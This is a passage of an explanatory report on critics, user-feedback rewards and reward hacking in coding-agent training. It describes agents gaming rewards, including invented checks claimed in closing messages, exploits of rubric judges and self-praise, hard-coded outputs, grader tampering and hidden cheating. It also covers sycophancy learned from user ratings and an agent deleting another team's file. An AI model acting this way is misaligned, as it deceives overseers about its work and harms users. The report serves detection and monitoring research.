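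Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acts as its own critic on tasks without verifiable rewards, according to Kimi's own account. It grades work such as research reports against rubrics. According to a summary titled *Kimi K2*, the critic first learns from public and in-house preference datasets, then compares pairs of responses. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating it on tasks with verifiable rewards, where they can check its judgements.

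Practice on checkable tasks might also improve a critic's judgement of work that can't be checked. It may do so for general skills such as spotting contradictions, but a critic can get better at judging mathematics without learning what readers want from a report. The critics that Wang and colleagues trained only on benchmark traces predicted developers' decisions no better than chance, so this kind of transfer needs to be tested directly.

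### Rewards from live users

Users' reactions can also serve as the reward directly, without a separate critic. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trained Tab, a model that suggests code while a developer types. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

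$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore gains by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones.

Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain was mostly a reduction in unwanted suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor gets plenty of feedback on which suggestions users accept.

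The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version describe choices the new one may no longer make. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect data for the next update. The cycle for its coding agent, Composer, is longer and includes automatic tests for serious regressions before each release. Jackson and colleagues say live training has an advantage over simulated tasks because it uses real users, whose behaviour is harder to simulate than a computer's. Composer improved in their comparison, but they did not include a version trained with unit tests for the same number of steps, so the comparison does not show whether user reactions work better than tests.

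Meta trained a reward model on a much rarer signal. The model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) predicts whether a user will give a chatbot's response a "Love" reaction. Across ten updates of the chatbot, the predicted and actual rates of Love reactions had a correlation of 0.95. With only ten points, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99. This correlation also shows only that the model can compare versions of the chatbot, which is easier than ranking individual responses.

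Love reactions mostly capture positive tone, so the researchers recommend using the reward model alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. A coding team that rewarded only friendly user replies would have a similar problem, because users might thank an agent for a confident summary of broken code.

The Qwen team also learned from users but chose not to use a reward model. In *The Verification Horizon*, they argue that a fixed model can't capture the variety of users' intentions, and that a stronger agent will exploit what it misses. They had a language model read 125,528 traces from software engineers at the company and classify each of the engineers' replies. Excluding the initial requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

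Their method, Span-KTO, treats the agent's work between two user messages as a span. It calculates an implicit reward for each span $S$:

$$r(S)=\sum_{t\in S}\left[\ln\pi(y_t)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is a token in the span, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the model during and before training. The reward is positive if the span has become more likely. Training raises the reward for work that users approved of, lowers it for work they criticised, and teaches the model to imitate work that received a neutral reply.

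The trained model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated all the work regardless of feedback. Discarding the criticised work lowered the average on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, while giving it 80% of its normal weight raised the average to 44.4%. Criticised work can still contain many correct steps. However, a weight of 50% gave 35.1%, which is worse than discarding the work, so some of these differences may be noise.

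### Which critics learned from people

"Critic" refers to models trained on very different labels in these systems. The table also includes the systems that reward the agent without a separate critic.

| System | Source of the reward's labels | Comparison in training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | Unit tests | Unit tests |
| Yao and colleagues' rubrics | Unit tests, through GPT-5.6 Sol | Unit tests |
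| ExecuCritic | Unit tests | Unit tests |
| RLAC, for code | Outside checks of proposed tests | A reward model and test results |
| Kimi K2 | Preference datasets, then verifiable tasks | None described |
| Meta's reward model | Users' Love reactions | None described |
| Cursor's Tab and Composer | Users' actions, no separate critic | Earlier versions |
| Span-KTO | Users' replies, no separate critic | Imitation |

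None of these experiments compares unit tests with a critic trained on human feedback as rewards for the same coding agent. The favourable results for SWE-RM, the rubrics and ExecuCritic show that a model can turn test results into a more informative reward, but not that merges, code survival or complaints would work as well. Wang and colleagues trained a critic on real outcomes, but used it to choose attempts and fine-tuning traces, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

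The closest comparison is in Wu and colleagues' work on biographies. Before training, 65.3% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct. Training with ArmoRM, a reward model based on ratings of chat responses, raised this to 72.3%, while training with a reward based on checking every claim against Wikipedia raised it to 86.7%. But the researchers graded the biographies with the same kind of check, which favours the model trained on it. Also, ArmoRM was designed to judge general quality, not factual accuracy.

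Wang and colleagues' critic is public, so a team could compare these rewards directly on a coding agent. It could train three copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts, rewarding one with unit tests, one with the critic and one with both. Hidden tests would measure whether the code works, and maintainers who don't know which reward produced each patch could judge whether they would merge it. If the models were graded only with tests, the one trained with tests would have the same kind of advantage that the Wikipedia checks had.

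## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Every critic, rubric and test suite has errors, so an agent can raise any of these rewards without doing the task better. The errors may be too rare in ordinary work for a team to notice, but training can make them common.

### Why training finds rare errors

The standard objective rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the starting model, with a weight of $\beta$. Its exact solution is

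$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so each attempt's starting probability grows exponentially with its score. A smaller $\beta$ lets the agent move further from its starting behaviour.

Suppose an agent's attempts at the export button come in three kinds. The critic gives ordinary attempts a score of 0.6, and 60% of them work. In 10% of attempts, the agent tries several date filters. These score 0.8, and 80% work. In one attempt in 1,000, the agent checks nothing but describes a thorough check in its closing message. These score 1, but only 20% work.

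| $\beta$ | Careful attempts | Invented checks | Critic's average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.62 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 3% | 0.70 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 32% | 0.84 | 59% |
| 0.03 | 11% | 89% | 0.98 | 27% |

Before training, the average score almost equals the success rate, so a calibration test would not reveal a problem. At first, training makes careful work more common, and the agent improves. Then the invented checks replace careful work because they score highest.

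Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the "gold" reward, which stands for real quality, rises to a peak and then declines as training continues. Three studies from 2026 examine the same problem in rewards based on rubrics.

### Errors in the judge and gaps in the rubric

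In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. A language model judge marked each answer against a rubric, and the weighted share of criteria met was the reward. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models from different companies marked answers against the same criteria, but these marks were not used in training.

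The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last check, and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

These levels probably overstate the judges' usual error rates, because a mark that has just changed is more likely to be a borderline case. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge had wrongly accepted only about 10% of all medical criteria. The upward trend is better evidence of hacking than the levels are. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also suggest hacking. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge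 kept improving.

The judges made three kinds of error in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, that implied a required point without stating it, or that made a related point instead of the required one. For example, a judge using a coding rubric might mark "exports the filtered rows and handles an empty selection" as met when the code only exports the filtered rows. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

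A better judge can't penalize faults that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so writing more was an easy way to raise the reward.

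The stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Language models gave the quality ratings, and each setting had a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The remaining loss didn't show up on HealthBench, probably because HealthBench also uses rubrics that mostly reward answers for what they include. A second rubric is therefore a poor check on the first if both fail to penalize the same faults.

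### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell when hacking starts or which bias caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted the biases themselves. Their reward was

$$r=r_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is a judge's rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a fixed format, a blessing, and praise for the response itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on two kinds of task, and hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

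The odds ratio in the table describes the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
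| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Hacking began sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good work. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it is worrying because critics learn to reward signs of good work. An agent may soon find easy ways to imitate those signs, such as mentioning testing in its closing message.

Self-praise took the longest to exploit on both tasks but was the most harmful bias. On an instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training with the clean reward, and 23.7% after training with the self-praise bonus.

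### Changing the rubric at every step

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make shortcuts raise the reward less reliably. At each training step, their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of a question's criteria before calculating the reward. It scores all attempts at the question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

Suppose two responses each score 3 points above their group's average, one by meeting a single criterion worth 3 points and the other by meeting three worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both keep an average lead of 1.5 points. But its standard deviation is 1.5 points for the first response and 0.87 for the second, so training rewards the single-criterion shortcut less consistently. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this reasoning as an intuition, not an established explanation.

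GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers on separate benchmarks. The table shows Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria removed | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
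| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have given 67.5%, ten points more than the late average with dropout. Removing 60% of the medical criteria was worse than removing none.

The smaller gains may not be reliable. The researchers repeated 50% dropout only for the 4-billion-parameter medical model. It scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. A variant that removes similar criteria together, so that a near-copy can't keep rewarding the same shortcut, outperformed ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. Including both runs of each method reduces the 2.8-point gain to less than one point.

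### How often agents game tests

A coding agent can cheat on tests by hard-coding the expected outputs, tampering with the grading system or finding a published solution. NIST, the US standards institute, calls the last method "solution contamination" and describes an example from SWE-bench Verified.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the instructions and the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents running on frontier models cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

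The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, covers ordinary agent tasks instead of unit tests. As of December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

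The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Rates across five models ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news article (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI suspects that training methods matter more than capability.

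### Which rewards are easier to exploit, notice and repair

None of these studies trains the same agent against both a critic and tests to see which it exploits first. A critic is probably easier to exploit, because an agent can raise its score just by changing what it writes. An agent can cheat on tests only if they leave something unchecked or it has access to something it shouldn't. A team can remove some of that access by grading the code in a fresh environment with its own copy of the tests.

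Cheating on tests is also easier to notice, because it often leaves evidence in the files or commands. A second, hidden set of tests can expose hard-coded answers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The agent's own account is less useful. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning and, when asked, described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

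When an agent exploits a critic, each response may look fine on its own, with the problem visible only in the trend across responses. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments, monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of six runs. An AI agent that compared early and late responses detected it in all six, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Every run contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

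As with honest errors, tests are easier to repair than critics, and a team can sometimes stop the hacking by restricting access to a file. A rubric may need a new criterion, such as a penalty for describing checks that never happened. These repairs don't change what the agent has already learned, so training should resume from a version of the agent saved before the hacking began.

### Learning to please users

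A reward model trained on users' reactions can teach an agent to please people instead of helping them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

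Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.6 from a model of user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have half the weight of the main reward, the honest answer wins by 1.10 to 1.05. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.4, so changing the weight alone is enough to make the agent learn to flatter.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small comparison test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that comparison tests and thumbs ratings both encourage sycophancy. If so, the comparison test was likely to repeat the reward's error instead of exposing it. The update combined several changes, so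 OpenAI's account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

Developers can run an agent's code, which makes them harder to mislead than people asking for personal advice. But many merge changes within minutes, and a critic trained on those merges could reward a reassuring summary. Code survival depends less on first impressions, though an agent could raise it by adding unneeded code. A simple check is to score the same traces with and without the agent's closing message. If removing the message changes many scores but an engineer finds no difference in the code, the critic is relying too much on the message.

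### A monitoring routine

A team needs a measure of success that isn't used in training and doesn't share the reward's weaknesses. For a coding agent, it could use hidden tests on 300 tasks and have an engineer review a smaller sample. A stronger judge can help if it also assesses overall quality without the rubric. The team should run these checks every 20 to 25 steps, as both rubric studies did, and compare the results with the training reward on the same tasks.

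In this invented example, the critic starts out 10 points too generous:

| Step | Critic's average score | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 100 | 68% | 57% | 11 |
| 200 | 75% | 60% | 15 |
| 300 | 83% | 58% | 25 |
| 400 | 90% | 53% | 37 |

The critic's score keeps rising after step 200 while the hidden-test result falls, which is a warning sign of reward hacking. The initial gap could be a constant bias, which needn't affect training.

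For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model answers questions with the rubric in its instructions, and they then calculate how much less likely it would be to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the difference reached its lowest point within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. The signal can't detect a fault in the rubric itself, so it doesn't replace the independent measure.

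Old labels may not cover behaviour the agent has learned recently. When the gap between the critic's scores and the hidden test results widens, an engineer should label a random sample of recent traces, along with those on which the two disagree most. The engineer can use the random sample to estimate how common the problem is, and the disagreements help identify it. The team can then add both sets to the critic's training data, holding out part of the random sample to test the new version.

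The team should set the stopping rule before training begins, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. With 300 tasks, the difference between two success rates can have a standard error of about four points, so a single two-point drop is weak evidence of a real decline. A reasonable rule is to stop when the independent measure stays below its best value for three checks in a row while the training reward rises, then return to the saved version that scored best on the independent measure. That score may be partly luck, so the team should measure the version's final success rate on new tasks.
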